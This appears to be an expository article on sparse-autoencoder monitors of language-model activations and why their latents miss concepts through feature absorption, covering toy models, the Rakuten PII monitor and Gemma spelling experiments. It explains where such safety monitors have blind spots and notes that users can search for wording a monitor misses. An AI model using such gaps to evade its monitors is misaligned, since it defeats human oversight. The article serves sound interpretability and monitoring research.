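# Whether monitors built on sparse dictionaries miss concepts that appear only in combination

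## What a dictionary-based monitor is, and four ways a concept can come mixed with others

A dictionary-based monitor checks a language model's internal state instead of its text. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites that state as a short list of active entries from a large learned dictionary, and the monitor raises an alarm when certain entries appear. Developers want such monitors to detect concepts such as harmful requests, deception and leaked personal data. Here, a concept means any property of the text or of the model's state that a monitor should detect.

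The Japanese internet company Rakuten runs a monitor of this sort on the messages that users send to its AI agent. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, a 2025 account by Goodfire, the interpretability company that worked on the project, describes how the monitor must classify each token (a word or a piece of one) in an English or Japanese message as part of a personal name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these. Software can then filter out the personal data before further processing. Missed cases were the main worry, because an undetected phone number goes on into the rest of the system.

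Suppose one dictionary entry looks like a detector for personal names. It responds to "Maria", "Tanaka" and "O'Brien", and to nothing else that an engineer has checked. It could still fail to respond to one particular name. An entity is a particular thing or word, and an attribute is a property that many entities can share. A language or a fixed way of phrasing a request can also count as an entity here. The general question is whether an entry that looks like a detector for an attribute can fail to respond when the attribute occurs with a particular entity.

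### Activations and superposition

When a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a vector of numbers, called the activation, for each token. Rakuten's monitor reads activations of 4,096 numbers from a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs alongside the one that answers users.

Much of the research on these vectors starts from the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear if each concept $i$ has a direction $W_i$ and a text that contains several concepts with strengths $x_1, x_2, \dots$ produces the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$. In a linear representation, a phone number in a Japanese message moves the activation some distance along a "phone number" direction and some distance along a "Japanese" direction.

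A vector of 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably has to represent many more concepts than that. To study how a network might do this, Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were present most of the time, a network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was rare, it stored more than two, at narrower angles. Storing more concepts than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it causes interference between concepts. Five evenly spaced directions in a plane lie 72 degrees apart, so a concept of strength 1 also registers as about 0.31 along each neighbouring direction. Interference is less of a problem in thousands of dimensions, because a network can keep a great many directions almost perpendicular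 and rare concepts seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues note that it is uncertain how far these toy results carry over to real networks. If they carry over, no single coordinate of an activation stands for a single concept, and reading off the concepts requires finding their directions first.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE is an attempt to find them without labels. It has two halves. For an activation $h$ with $d$ numbers, the encoder computes

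$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the result:

$$\hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The vector $f$ has $m$ entries, with $m$ much larger than $d$ (32,768 in Rakuten's case, eight times 4,096). Each entry is a latent, which fires when its value $f_i$ is above zero. It then adds $f_i$ times its decoder direction, column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, to the reconstruction. The encoder determines when a latent fires and the decoder determines what it contributes, but the equations don't require the two to agree.

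The function $\sigma$ keeps most latents at zero, and SAE designs do this in different ways. ReLU sets negative values to zero. JumpReLU lets a value through only if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent, and Mallagundla and Patel (2026) use it for a topic monitor in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ highest values for each token and sets the rest to zero. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) observes that this makes firing relative. A latent can be set to zero despite clear evidence for its concept, because $k$ others scored higher. This could happen to a phone-number latent when a message combines a phone number with a lot of other content.

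Training adjusts both halves to minimise a loss such as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|\right].$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second, the sparsity term, penalises active latents with weight $\lambda$. (A TopK SAE can omit this term, since $k$ already caps the number of active latents.) If two codes reconstruct the activation equally well, the one with the smaller total activation has the lower loss, which in practice tends to mean fewer active latents. L0 is the average number of active latents per token.

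The loss rewards only this. It has no term for whether a latent fires on every instance of a human concept, or whether the concept has a latent at all. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats the recovery of any particular structure as something researchers have to test separately. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes how the loss pushes general latents, as dictionaries grow, to split into specific ones or lose part of their range to them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, defines the second effect, feature absorption, as the failure of a general latent to fire because a more specific latent has taken over its direction.

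The reconstruction is also never perfect. The difference $e = h - \hat{h}$ is the reconstruction error, and if a concept is represented in $e$, no latent can detect it.

### Four monitors on the same activation

The experiments on this subject compare four kinds of monitor, which differ in how much of the activation they read. In the formulas, $w$ and $b$ are weights and an offset fitted to labelled examples.

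| Monitor | Score |
|---|---|
| Threshold on one latent | $f_j$ |
| k-sparse probe | $\sum_{i \in S} w_i f_i + b$, where $S$ contains $k$ chosen latents |
| Probe on the reconstruction | $w \cdot \hat{h} + b$ |
| Dense probe | $w \cdot h + b$ |

A threshold on one latent is the simplest dictionary-based monitor and the easiest to explain to an outsider. Someone picks latent $j$ because it seems to stand for the concept, and the monitor raises an alarm when $f_j$ exceeds a fixed value.

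To build a k-sparse probe, the engineer first chooses $k$ latents. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, fit a classifier on all latents with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero, keep the $k$ latents with the largest weights, and train again on those. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a simpler rule, which compares each latent's average value on examples with and without the concept. It also found that probes using only the single best latent did about as well on dictionaries with components frozen at random values as on fully trained ones. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance, so a good score on the data used to choose a latent is weak evidence that it tracks the concept elsewhere.

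The baseline is a dense probe, a linear classifier on the whole activation that needs labels but no dictionary. Lamsiyah and colleagues hold that anyone who proposes a probe on latents for a known concept should compare it with a supervised probe on the original activations, given the same information. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) does this for a model of particle events. It also uses k-sparse probes, which read only k latents, to measure how many latents a concept takes. For language models, it is unsettled which kind of probe works better. Mallagundla and Patel list results on both sides, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports no consistent gain from adding SAEs to strong baselines.

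A probe on the reconstruction helps locate a failure. Because $\hat{h}$ is a weighted sum of decoder directions, the probe's score adds up the contributions of all active latents, each scaled by how far its decoder direction points along $w$. If the latent for "phone number" is inactive but another latent carries the phone-number direction, this probe can still detect it. Since $h = \hat{h} + e$, applying the same weights to the activation and to its reconstruction gives scores that differ by exactly $w \cdot e$. If the dense probe catches a case and the same probe on the reconstruction misses it, the information was in the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct. If both probes catch it but the single latent misses it, the dictionary preserved the information, and the monitor used the wrong latent or too few latents.

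### Recall, AUC and a change of data

Suppose an engineer tests a latent for phone numbers on eight English messages. The latent's values are 9, 7, 4 and 0 on the four messages with a phone number, and 2, 0, 0 and 0 on the four without. With the threshold at 3, the monitor flags three messages, all of which contain a phone number. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is therefore 1. Its recall, the share of true cases that it flags, is 3 out of 4, or 0.75.

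AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, counting a tie as half, so it does not depend on the threshold. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Here there are 16 positive-negative pairs. The positives at 9, 7 and 4 score above the negative in all twelve of their pairs. The silent positive, at 0, scores below the negative at 2 and ties with the three negatives at 0, which adds 1.5. The AUC is 13.5/16, or 0.84.

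The engineer runs the same monitor on eight Japanese messages. The positives score 5, 0, 0 and 0, and the negatives score 2, 0, 0 and 0, as before. Recall falls to 0.25 and AUC to 0.53, which is close to chance. Precision is still 1, so someone who reviews only the alarms would notice nothing wrong.

The Japanese messages in this example are out of distribution (OOD), meaning that they differ systematically from the data the engineer used to build the monitor. Goodfire faced a real shift of this kind. It trained its probes on synthetic messages to avoid training on customers' personal data, but the production messages varied more in format and length and contained a different mix of names, addresses and numbers.

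When a latent is zero on a missed case, as in the example, the case gets the same score as most harmless messages, so lowering the threshold cannot catch it without flagging nearly everything. A dense probe's scores have no such floor, so lowering its threshold can still catch a case that scored just below it.

Average recall can also hide this failure. If 1,000 messages contain a personal name, 20 of them contain one particular name, and the latent fires on all but those 20, then recall is 98 percent overall and zero for that name. A test for such gaps has to report recall for each entity separately.

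### Four situations

"Mixed with something else" covers at least four different situations, and they put different demands on a monitor.

**Situation 1: the entity implies the attribute.** Every poodle is a dog, so the concept "poodle" never occurs without "dog", while "dog" often occurs without "poodle". Chanin and colleagues call the broader concept in such a pair the parent and the narrower one the child. Once a dictionary has a latent for poodles, a separate "dog" latent may be unnecessary on texts about poodles. *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives an example from a small language model. In a dictionary with 300 latents, one latent fires on female names and on words such as "she", "her" and "girl". A dictionary with 1,000 latents has a similar female-words latent that often doesn't fire on "Lily", and it also has a latent for Lily and a few similar names. Anyone who used that female-words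 latent as a detector would miss many occurrences of "Lily".

**Situation 2: the attribute always accompanies one other concept in the dictionary's training data.** If phone numbers appeared in the training data only inside order forms, the SAE's training objective would not favour giving them a latent separate from "order form". Zhang and colleagues describe the general case, in which two human concepts fall within the same smallest region that a dictionary's latents can mark out, so no combination of those latents can distinguish them. A monitor built on these latents can then miss the attribute when it later appears alone. If the two concepts have perpendicular directions and equal strength, a latent that reads their sum gets half its usual input from a phone number in a chat message, and it does not activate if its threshold is higher than that. A dense probe avoids this problem only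 if its own labelled examples include phone numbers outside order forms.

**Situation 3: the attribute and the entity are each familiar, but their combination is new.** A monitor's training data may include medical details in many messages and a certain customer's name in many others, but never the two together. If concepts add up, as in a linear representation, the latent for medical details should fire as usual. It can fail to fire if the name's direction interferes with it, if other latents fill the $k$ places of a TopK code, or if the model represents the pair as something other than a sum. The dense probe may also fail, since the combination can be as new to it as to the dictionary.

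**Situation 4: the target is itself a conjunction.** Many safety monitors target a combination, such as a dangerous topic together with a request to act on it. A chemistry student may ask how nerve agents affect the body, and a cook may ask for step-by-step instructions. The monitor should flag an input only when the dangerous topic and the request for instructions occur together. Zhang and colleagues model a conjunction as an intersection, the set of inputs on which every one of several chosen latents fires. They distinguish detection, where that set covers every instance of the target, from separation, where it also excludes everything else. Adding latents to the intersection makes it more exact but lowers recall. If two latents each catch 90 percent of cases and their misses are independent, both fire on only 81 percent. A linear probe has a different weakness. Because it adds up evidence,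 a very strong signal for the topic can push the score over the threshold even without a request.

Situation 2 is the only one in which the dictionary's training data lack the examples needed to separate the two concepts. Adding a few thousand chat messages with phone numbers might well fix it. The training data already contain many dogs that are not poodles, so a dog latent that skips poodles comes from the training objective, and more data of the same kind would not obviously help.

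### Missed cases and the limits of top examples

How much a gap matters depends on what the dictionary is for. Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position*, a 2026 conference paper, consider SAEs especially powerful for discovering unknown concepts but say they may be less effective for acting on known ones. A researcher exploring a model can learn from a latent that fires on only a third of the relevant texts, because it shows that the model represents something of the kind, and further work can fill in the rest. A monitor's user, however, takes the absence of an alarm to mean that nothing is wrong. Someone can review and correct a false alarm, but a miss gives them nothing to review. A miss can also keep a second defence from running. Mallagundla and Patel mention Constitutional Classifiers++, a jailbreak defence in which a probe that takes little compute screens activations before a larger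 classifier is used. The larger classifier never examines traffic that the probe lets through. Users who want to evade a monitor can also search for wording that it misses.

The usual way of naming latents does little to expose such gaps. Researchers typically collect the texts on which a latent fires most strongly and look for what they have in common. These texts can show the latent's precision, which is how often the concept is present when the latent fires, at least at high values. Measuring recall requires all the texts that contain the concept, and the list leaves out those on which the latent did not fire. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, give the example of a latent whose top texts are all harmful requests. The latent might fire on all harmful requests or only on a narrow selection of them, and researchers cannot tell which from the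 list. Lamsiyah and colleagues accordingly class a label that rests only on selected activating examples as weak evidence.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) includes an early attempt to measure how often latents fail to activate on text that contains their concept. Its interpretability team presented the work as preliminary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 snippets for their relevance to concepts that Anthropic had earlier matched with latents in another Claude model. The latents for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions did not activate on most of the snippets that contained their concept. One miss was a passage about Angkor Wat, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had rated 9 out of 10 for relevance to monuments and tourist destinations.

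Tian and colleagues designed a test that doesn't depend on labels, since a name like "tourist attractions" may have been too broad for what the latent tracked. They gave a language model 15 texts on which a latent fired, with no label, and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. Sensitivity is the share of new texts on which the latent fires. In a dictionary with about a million latents for the model Gemma 2 2B, most of the latents they tested did well. But of 1,347 that an automatic test had rated highly interpretable, 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. People who compared the missed texts with the originals judged 79 percent of them indistinguishable, against 83 percent for texts on which the latent had fired. So roughly one in sixteen of the highly rated latents had a serious gap. The test excluded 79 percent of the latents at this dictionary size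 because they fired too rarely or failed on shortened versions of their own examples. The rate of serious gaps among those is unknown.

Rewording a text can stop a latent from firing. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts and checked which latents of a TopK SAE for GPT-2 kept firing. Among latents that fire on between 0.5 and 5 percent of activations, the chance of still firing after a paraphrase fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as $k$ rose from 32 to 128. Latents that had barely made it into the top $k$ dropped out 94.1 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent for those furthest above the cutoff. Some of these latents may track the wording itself, in which case they should stop firing. The cause is also in dispute. Dictionary width made almost no difference in these experiments, while Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity in wider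 dictionaries and higher sensitivity where more latents were active. The two groups used different models and tests, so neither result refutes the other.

When a latent doesn't fire on text that contains its concept, a different latent may be firing for that concept instead. When Anthropic's team looked at the places that the brain-science latent had missed, they found another latent that tended to fire close to the word "brain". For tourist attractions, a latent they had not originally picked fired on every snippet rated 9 or more.

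## A four-concept toy model: why training for sparsity leaves gaps in a general latent

Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a real language model, so it is hard to tell a gap in a latent from a label that is too broad. Chanin and colleagues avoided this problem by training SAEs on artificial activations built from four known concepts.

### The experiment

Each concept was a unit vector in 50 dimensions, at right angles to the other three. The researchers generated each activation by choosing at random which concepts were present and adding their vectors. Concept 0 was present in 25 percent of the activations, and concepts 1, 2 and 3 in 5 percent each. The researchers then trained an SAE with four latents, one for each concept, on 100 million of these activations.

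When the four concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. Each latent fired on exactly one concept, and its decoder direction matched that concept's vector.

The researchers then made concept 1 occur only together with concept 0, while keeping it in 5 percent of activations overall. This makes concept 0 a parent, like "starts with S", and concept 1 its child, like "short". The latents for concepts 2 and 3 came out as before. The latent for concept 0 kept the right decoder direction, but its encoder acquired a negative component along concept 1, and it fired on concept 0 only when concept 1 was absent. The latent for concept 1 fired at the right times, but its decoder direction became a mixture of both concepts. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a blog post on the same experiment, reports that the parent's latent fired at 0.99 when the parent occurred alone.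 When parent and child occurred together, the parent's latent was at 0 and the child's fired at 1.42.

As a detector for concept 0, the general latent has no false positives. Its recall is 0.20/0.25, or 80 percent overall, but zero on activations that contain the child. Its AUC is 0.90 overall and 0.5 if the only positives are those with the child. A dense probe along concept 0's direction outputs 1 whenever the concept is present and 0 otherwise. It works equally well on the SAE's reconstructions because they match these activations almost exactly. A probe on two latents, the general one and the child's, would also detect every case.

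A single latent could also have detected concept 0 perfectly, but training led the SAE to a different solution. Zhang and colleagues prove that one ReLU latent can separate a concept from everything else if the smallest convex region around the concept's examples does not overlap the smallest convex region around the rest. The toy data meet this condition because a flat boundary halfway along concept 0's direction separates all of that concept's examples from the others.

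### What the gap saves

The gaps come from the sparsity term of the loss, which penalises L1, the sum of the latents' values. When the parent and child occur together, the input is $p + c$, where $p$ is the parent's vector and $c$ is the child's.

| | Separate latents | Merged latent |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | $p$ and $c$ | $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$ |
| Values on $p$ alone | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
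| Values on $p + c$ | 1 and 1 | 0 and $\sqrt{2}$ |
| Active latents on $p + c$ | 2 | 1 |
| L1 on $p + c$ | 2 | $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ |

Both dictionaries rebuild both inputs exactly. The merged one needs an encoder that switches the general latent off when the child is present, and a ReLU encoder can do this with one subtraction:

$$f_{\text{general}} = \text{ReLU}\big((p - c)\cdot h\big), \qquad f_{\text{merged}} = \text{ReLU}\big(\sqrt{2}\,c\cdot h\big).$$

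On $h = p$ these give 1 and 0. On $h = p + c$ the first gives $1 - 1 = 0$ and the second gives $\sqrt{2}$, which the decoder multiplies by $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$ to return $p + c$. The trained SAE's values of 0.99 and 1.42 match this solution closely.

At the toy model's rates, the parent appears alone in 20 percent of activations and with the child in 5 percent. Merging lowers the average L1 from these two concepts from 0.30 to 0.27, and the average number of active latents from 0.30 to 0.25. These reductions are small, but merging does not increase reconstruction error, so it lowers the total loss at any positive penalty weight.

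SAEs without an L1 penalty have a similar incentive. In a batch TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of latents per batch of inputs, merging two concepts into one latent frees a slot for another latent that can improve the reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues trained one on twelve concepts, with the parent present in 40 percent of inputs and the child in 60 percent of those, and again saw clear absorption. If absorption were complete, the general latent would fire only when the parent appeared without the child, so its recall would be only 40 percent.

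In the main experiment, every concept had a strength of exactly 1. When the parent's strength varied, the general latent sometimes fired weakly alongside the merged one, which the researchers call partial absorption. With the child at strength 1, the general latent fired at 0.22 when the parent's strength was 1, at 0.12 when it was 0.9, and not at all when it was 0.75. The merged latent stayed near 1.27 throughout. These values fit a merged latent that supplies the child at full strength and the parent at about 0.78, with the general latent making up any shortfall. Because the general latent cannot go below zero, it does not fire when the parent is weaker than 0.78. It fired at 1.00 on the parent alone, so a monitor with its threshold at half that value would still miss all of these joint inputs.

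The gap can appear even when the child sometimes occurs without the parent. In one variant, this was true of 5 percent of the child's occurrences. According to the blog post, the general latent then fired at 0.61 on joint inputs. When the researchers made the penalty four times as strong, the latent stopped firing on those inputs.

### The proof and what it assumes

Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the loss. They describe a path from a dictionary without absorption to one with full absorption, using a number $\delta$ that runs from 0 to 1:

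| | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| General latent | $p - \delta c$ | $p$ |
| Specific latent | $c$ | $c + \delta p$ |

On $p$ alone, the latents take the values 1 and 0 whatever $\delta$ is. On $p + c$ they take the values $1 - \delta$ and 1, and the decoder returns

$$(1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c.$$

Reconstruction is therefore perfect at every point on the path. If the parent occurs alone with probability $P_{\text{alone}}$ and with the child with probability $P_{\text{both}}$, the average L1 is

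$$P_{\text{both}}(2 - \delta) + P_{\text{alone}}.$$

The slope of the sparsity loss in $\delta$ is $-P_{\text{both}}$, so as long as the child occurs at all, the loss falls with every increase in absorption. The correct dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum of the sparsity loss. The argument does not depend on the L1 penalty. With a squared penalty, the joint input contributes $(1-\delta)^2 + 1$, which also falls as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1.

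The proof assumes perpendicular concepts of strength exactly 1, a child that never occurs without its parent, an SAE without bias terms, and weights that stay on this one path. It also lets the specific latent's decoder grow longer. At full absorption that decoder has length $\sqrt{2}$, so L1 on the joint input drops from 2 to 1. Many SAEs hold decoder directions at unit length, since training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making latents smaller and decoders longer. Under that rule the specific latent has to fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, and L1 on the joint input becomes

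$$1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}.$$

This also falls all the way from $\delta = 0$ to $\delta = 1$, but only to 1.41, so the conclusion holds with a smaller gain.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) removes much of the remaining dependence on the toy set-up. It assumes unit-length decoders and an L1 penalty, but nothing about how the data arose, and derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must satisfy. One consequence is that no latent in such a dictionary fires only while another is active, unless the two have the same direction. The path above gives an intuition for this. If $p$ and $c$ have cosine similarity $\kappa$, a small step $\delta$ lowers the general latent's value by $\delta$ and raises the specific latent's by about $\kappa\delta$, so the step reduces the L1 penalty for any $\kappa$ below 1.

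A "dog" latent and a "labrador" latent that both fire on every labrador violate Dorrell's condition. Absorption fixes this by making the two latents mutually exclusive, while independent concepts satisfy the condition from the start. This agrees with both halves of the toy experiment. Dorrell also tested the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small and found no violations among 3,700 latents (about 14 million pairs) on the kind of text the SAE had trained on. However, the theory describes an ideal code and does not account for the limits of a real encoder.

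Training also does not necessarily find the code with the lower loss. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that hierarchies of concepts give rise to absorption patterns that are partial minima of the loss, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder brings no improvement. Training that reaches such a pattern may have trouble leaving it.

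Absorption in the toy model requires the encoder and decoder to differ, because the general latent has encoder direction $p - c$ and decoder direction $p$. Forcing the two to share weights removes the gap in the four-concept model, and *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reports the same for ten concepts in nine dimensions, though with some reconstruction error. However, *Broken Latents*, a follow-up post, reports that SAEs with shared weights still showed problems of this kind on Gemma 2 2B. A toy model with 20 concepts and only five latents suggests why. The parent concept had no latent of its own, and the latents for its two children each included part of its direction.

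### Attributes that never appear alone

The general latent in the toy model stays useful because the parent usually occurs without the child. Many attributes, however, always occur with some child. A message never contains a personal name in general, only a particular one such as "Maria" or "Tanaka". The four-concept arithmetic extends to this case, though the extension below is a rough calculation and not a published result.

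Suppose there are $n$ entities, each with its own direction, and every input contains exactly one of them. The attribute has a direction of its own, perpendicular to the rest, and never occurs without an entity. A dictionary can either share one latent for the attribute among all entities or merge the attribute into latents for particular entities. Both options reconstruct perfectly, at these costs:

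| | Latents needed | Average L0 | Average L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities always carry the attribute, shared latent | $n + 1$ | 2 | 2 |
| Entities always carry the attribute, merged | $n$ | 1 | 1.41 |
| Entities carry it in a fraction $q$ of cases, shared latent | $n + 1$ | $1 + q$ | $1 + q$ |
| Entities carry it in a fraction $q$ of cases, merged | $2n$ | 1 | $1 + 0.41q$ |

If entities always carry the attribute, merging it into the entities' latents is better on every measure, including the number of latents. The shared latent would never fire, and training could drop it or reuse it. An engineer looking for a latent to monitor the attribute would find $n$ specific ones and no general one, while a dense probe along the attribute's direction would still output 1 on every input. If only some entities have their own latents, the general latent still represents the attribute for the others,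 and its recall is the share of the attribute's occurrences that come from them. In the four-concept model, that share is 80 percent.

Merging needs more latents than sharing when entities carry an attribute only sometimes. Suppose each of 1,000 customers' names appears next to a medical detail 5 percent of the time. Sharing needs 1,001 latents, one for each name and one for medical details. Merging needs 2,000, because each name requires one latent for its ordinary appearances and another for those with the medical detail. Merging saves about 0.03 of L1 per input, the same as in the four-concept model, but it now takes 999 extra latents, where before it took none. Using those latents to represent something else would probably lower the loss more. A shared latent for medical details should therefore survive in a small dictionary, but this becomes less likely as the dictionary grows. Dorrell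 shows that for a wide enough dictionary, one latent per data point is an optimal solution.

Two published toy models allow a partial check. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) illustrates the general idea with a "red triangle" latent that replaces separate latents for "red" and "triangle". *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, a blog post, tests it with two pairs of concepts that work like two colours and two shapes. Every input contained one colour and one shape. A small network compressed the inputs into two dimensions, and SAEs were trained on the result. In the first version, colour and shape always had equal strength. Of the five SAEs shown for this version, only one learned any colour or shape on its own; the others learned combinations. When the two strengths varied independently, SAEs learned the combinations even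 more cleanly. This agrees with the case in which the attribute never appears alone.

In another version, 75 percent of inputs contained only a colour or only a shape. More SAEs then learned separate latents for the concepts, but no choice of penalty or learning rate made them do so reliably.

Commenters on the post objected that if colours and shapes always occur in pairs, nothing in the data marks "red" as more real than "red triangle", and one of the researchers largely agreed for the first version. The objection is fair as a claim about what an SAE ought to recover, but someone who needs to detect red things still has no suitable latent. The design is also limited because two colours and two shapes make four concepts and four combinations, so the combinations required no additional latents. With five colours and three shapes, there would be eight concepts and 15 combinations, and the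 shared latents might have done better.

*Broken Latents* comes closer to testing the role of spare latents. Its SAE had eight latents for four independent concepts, each present in 20 percent of inputs. Two of the four extra latents died, and one duplicated another latent. The fourth became a combination latent for concepts 0 and 1. When both concepts were present, it fired and their individual latents did not. Each individual latent therefore missed about a fifth of its concept's occurrences, even though neither concept implied the other. The original experiment, which had exactly as many latents as concepts, found no such gaps between independent concepts. The comparison supports the arithmetic, although it rests on very small models.

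### Larger toy models

Absorption also appears in a somewhat larger toy model by Bussmann and colleagues, in which concepts form a tree and a child can occur only if its parent does. In a standard SAE, the parents' directions became mixed into the children's latents. A Matryoshka SAE, which must reconstruct the input from its first few latents alone as well as from all of them, recovered the true concepts. Its parent latents stayed active whichever child was present.

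Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, got a different result in a much more crowded experiment, which placed 256 concepts in 64 dimensions and varied the share of parent-child pairs, the penalty and the dictionary width. The mathematician Lionel Levine had proved that in the simplest case, with only a parent and its child, the optimal dictionary has one direction for the parent and one for the sum of the two, as in the absorbed solution above. Yet none of Plascencia's 200 main training runs produced a merged latent by the study's strict definition, and none recovered all the true concepts. Another 3,300 runs with a faster training method had the same outcome.

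The SAEs still reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly, but their codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones, and few latents aligned with any concept. On average, a latent fired on 23 to 48 percent of inputs, while no concept was present in more than about 3 percent. If a monitor raised an alarm whenever such a latent fired, its main problem would be false alarms.

Plascencia's result limits how far the loss arithmetic can predict the outcome of training, but it is weak evidence against absorption. The SAEs failed to recover the concepts even when there were no parent-child pairs, so there were no clean general latents that could develop gaps. Up to eight concepts were present at once on average, compared with 0.4 in the four-concept model, and the children were so rare that merging would have reduced the loss only slightly. The SAEs used the basic ReLU design, and Plascencia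 leaves open whether newer designs would do better on the same data. In dictionaries for real language models, Chanin and colleagues found latents that line up well with a general concept but still have gaps, such as a "starts with S" latent that doesn't activate on "short".

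## The "starts with S" latent that stays silent on "short"

A language model receives text as tokens rather than letters, and "short" is typically a single token that carries no information about its spelling. A model that gives the right first letter must therefore have learned it in training and must represent it in its activations. First letters suit a study of missed detections because it is always clear which words start with a given letter.

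Chanin and colleagues ran their main experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They used SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on that model.

### The spelling task

Each prompt contained a few words paired with their first letters ("tartan" with T, "mirth" with M) and then a new word, such as "dog", whose first letter the model had to supply. The researchers recorded the activation at the new word's token and trained one dense probe per letter on 80 percent of the words. They tested both the probes and the SAEs on the other 20 percent.

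For each letter, they then looked for the latent whose encoder direction had the highest cosine similarity with the probe (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). One or at most two latents had clearly higher similarity than the rest. Choosing the latent with a k-sparse probe at $k = 1$ gave nearly the same scores, so the results don't depend on how the researchers picked it.

They compared detectors by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. No SAE matched the dense probes. Letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in sparser dictionaries (those with a low L0), and the reverse in denser ones. Average F1 peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model's layers and about 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 differed between letters, though, and for rare letters such as Z it was the lowest available.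 No single dictionary could therefore provide the best monitor for all 26 letters.

### Latents 6510 and 1085

The "short" example comes from layer 3, in a dictionary with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 is 0.81, so its recall is at least 0.68. In a test prompt, it fires on one S word after another but not on "short", although the dense probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it.

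Another latent, number 1085, fires on "short" instead. It responds to variants of that word, such as "SHORT", and anyone who looked at its top examples would label it "the word short". Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly. A latent's contribution along the probe direction is its activation times this similarity, so latent 1085 adds about as much "starts with S" as latent 6510 does when it fires.

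To find out whether the model uses that contribution, the researchers ran an ablation: they set one latent to zero and measured the change in the model's answer. They first put the SAE's reconstruction into the model in place of the activation and added the reconstruction error back, so that nothing changed until they altered a latent. Their measure was

$$m = g_{\text{correct}} - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{\ell\,\neq\,\text{correct}} g_\ell,$$

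where $g_\ell$ is the model's logit for letter $\ell$, the raw score that it turns into a probability. Setting latent 1085 to zero lowered $m$ by more than 6. No other latent had an effect of even 0.5.

This alone doesn't show that latent 1085 carries the first letter. Without it, the model might no longer have enough information to identify the word, and might fail to spell it for that reason. The researchers therefore removed the probe direction $p$ (a vector of length 1) from the latent's decoder direction $d$, which leaves

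$$d' = d - (d \cdot p)\,p,$$

and repeated the ablation with what remained. The effect disappeared. A cosine similarity of 0.12 means that the removed part accounts for only about 1.4 percent of the squared length of $d$. The other 98.6 percent, which presumably holds whatever else the model represents about "short", made no significant difference to the spelling.

The activation contained the information, the model used it, and the dictionary preserved it in a different latent, 1085. A threshold on latent 6510 therefore misses "short". A dense probe catches it, and a probe on the reconstruction should too, since latent 1085 supplies about as much of the S direction as latent 6510 normally would. Adding latent 1085 to a k-sparse probe would fix the miss only for "short".

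A further experiment suggests that "short" is not an isolated case. The researchers tried to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for a word's true first letter and switching on the latent for a random one. With the best dictionaries, in layers 7 to 9, this often worked, but the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, because switching off the general latent does nothing on a word where it was already silent.

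### Counting absorbed words

A general latent can also split into several with little harm, which is ordinary feature splitting. In layer 0, one latent fires on words that start with a lowercase "l" and another on words that start with a capital "L". Someone who builds a monitor will find both latents. A probe on the two has an F1 about 0.08 higher than a probe on one, and each further latent adds less than 0.01. A measure of absorption has to exclude such cases, which Chanin and colleagues do as follows.

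1. Find the main latents for a letter. Train k-sparse probes with $k = 1, 2, 3$ and so on, and keep adding latents as long as each new one raises F1 by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words that the dense probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent. If a letter has more than 200, take a random 200.
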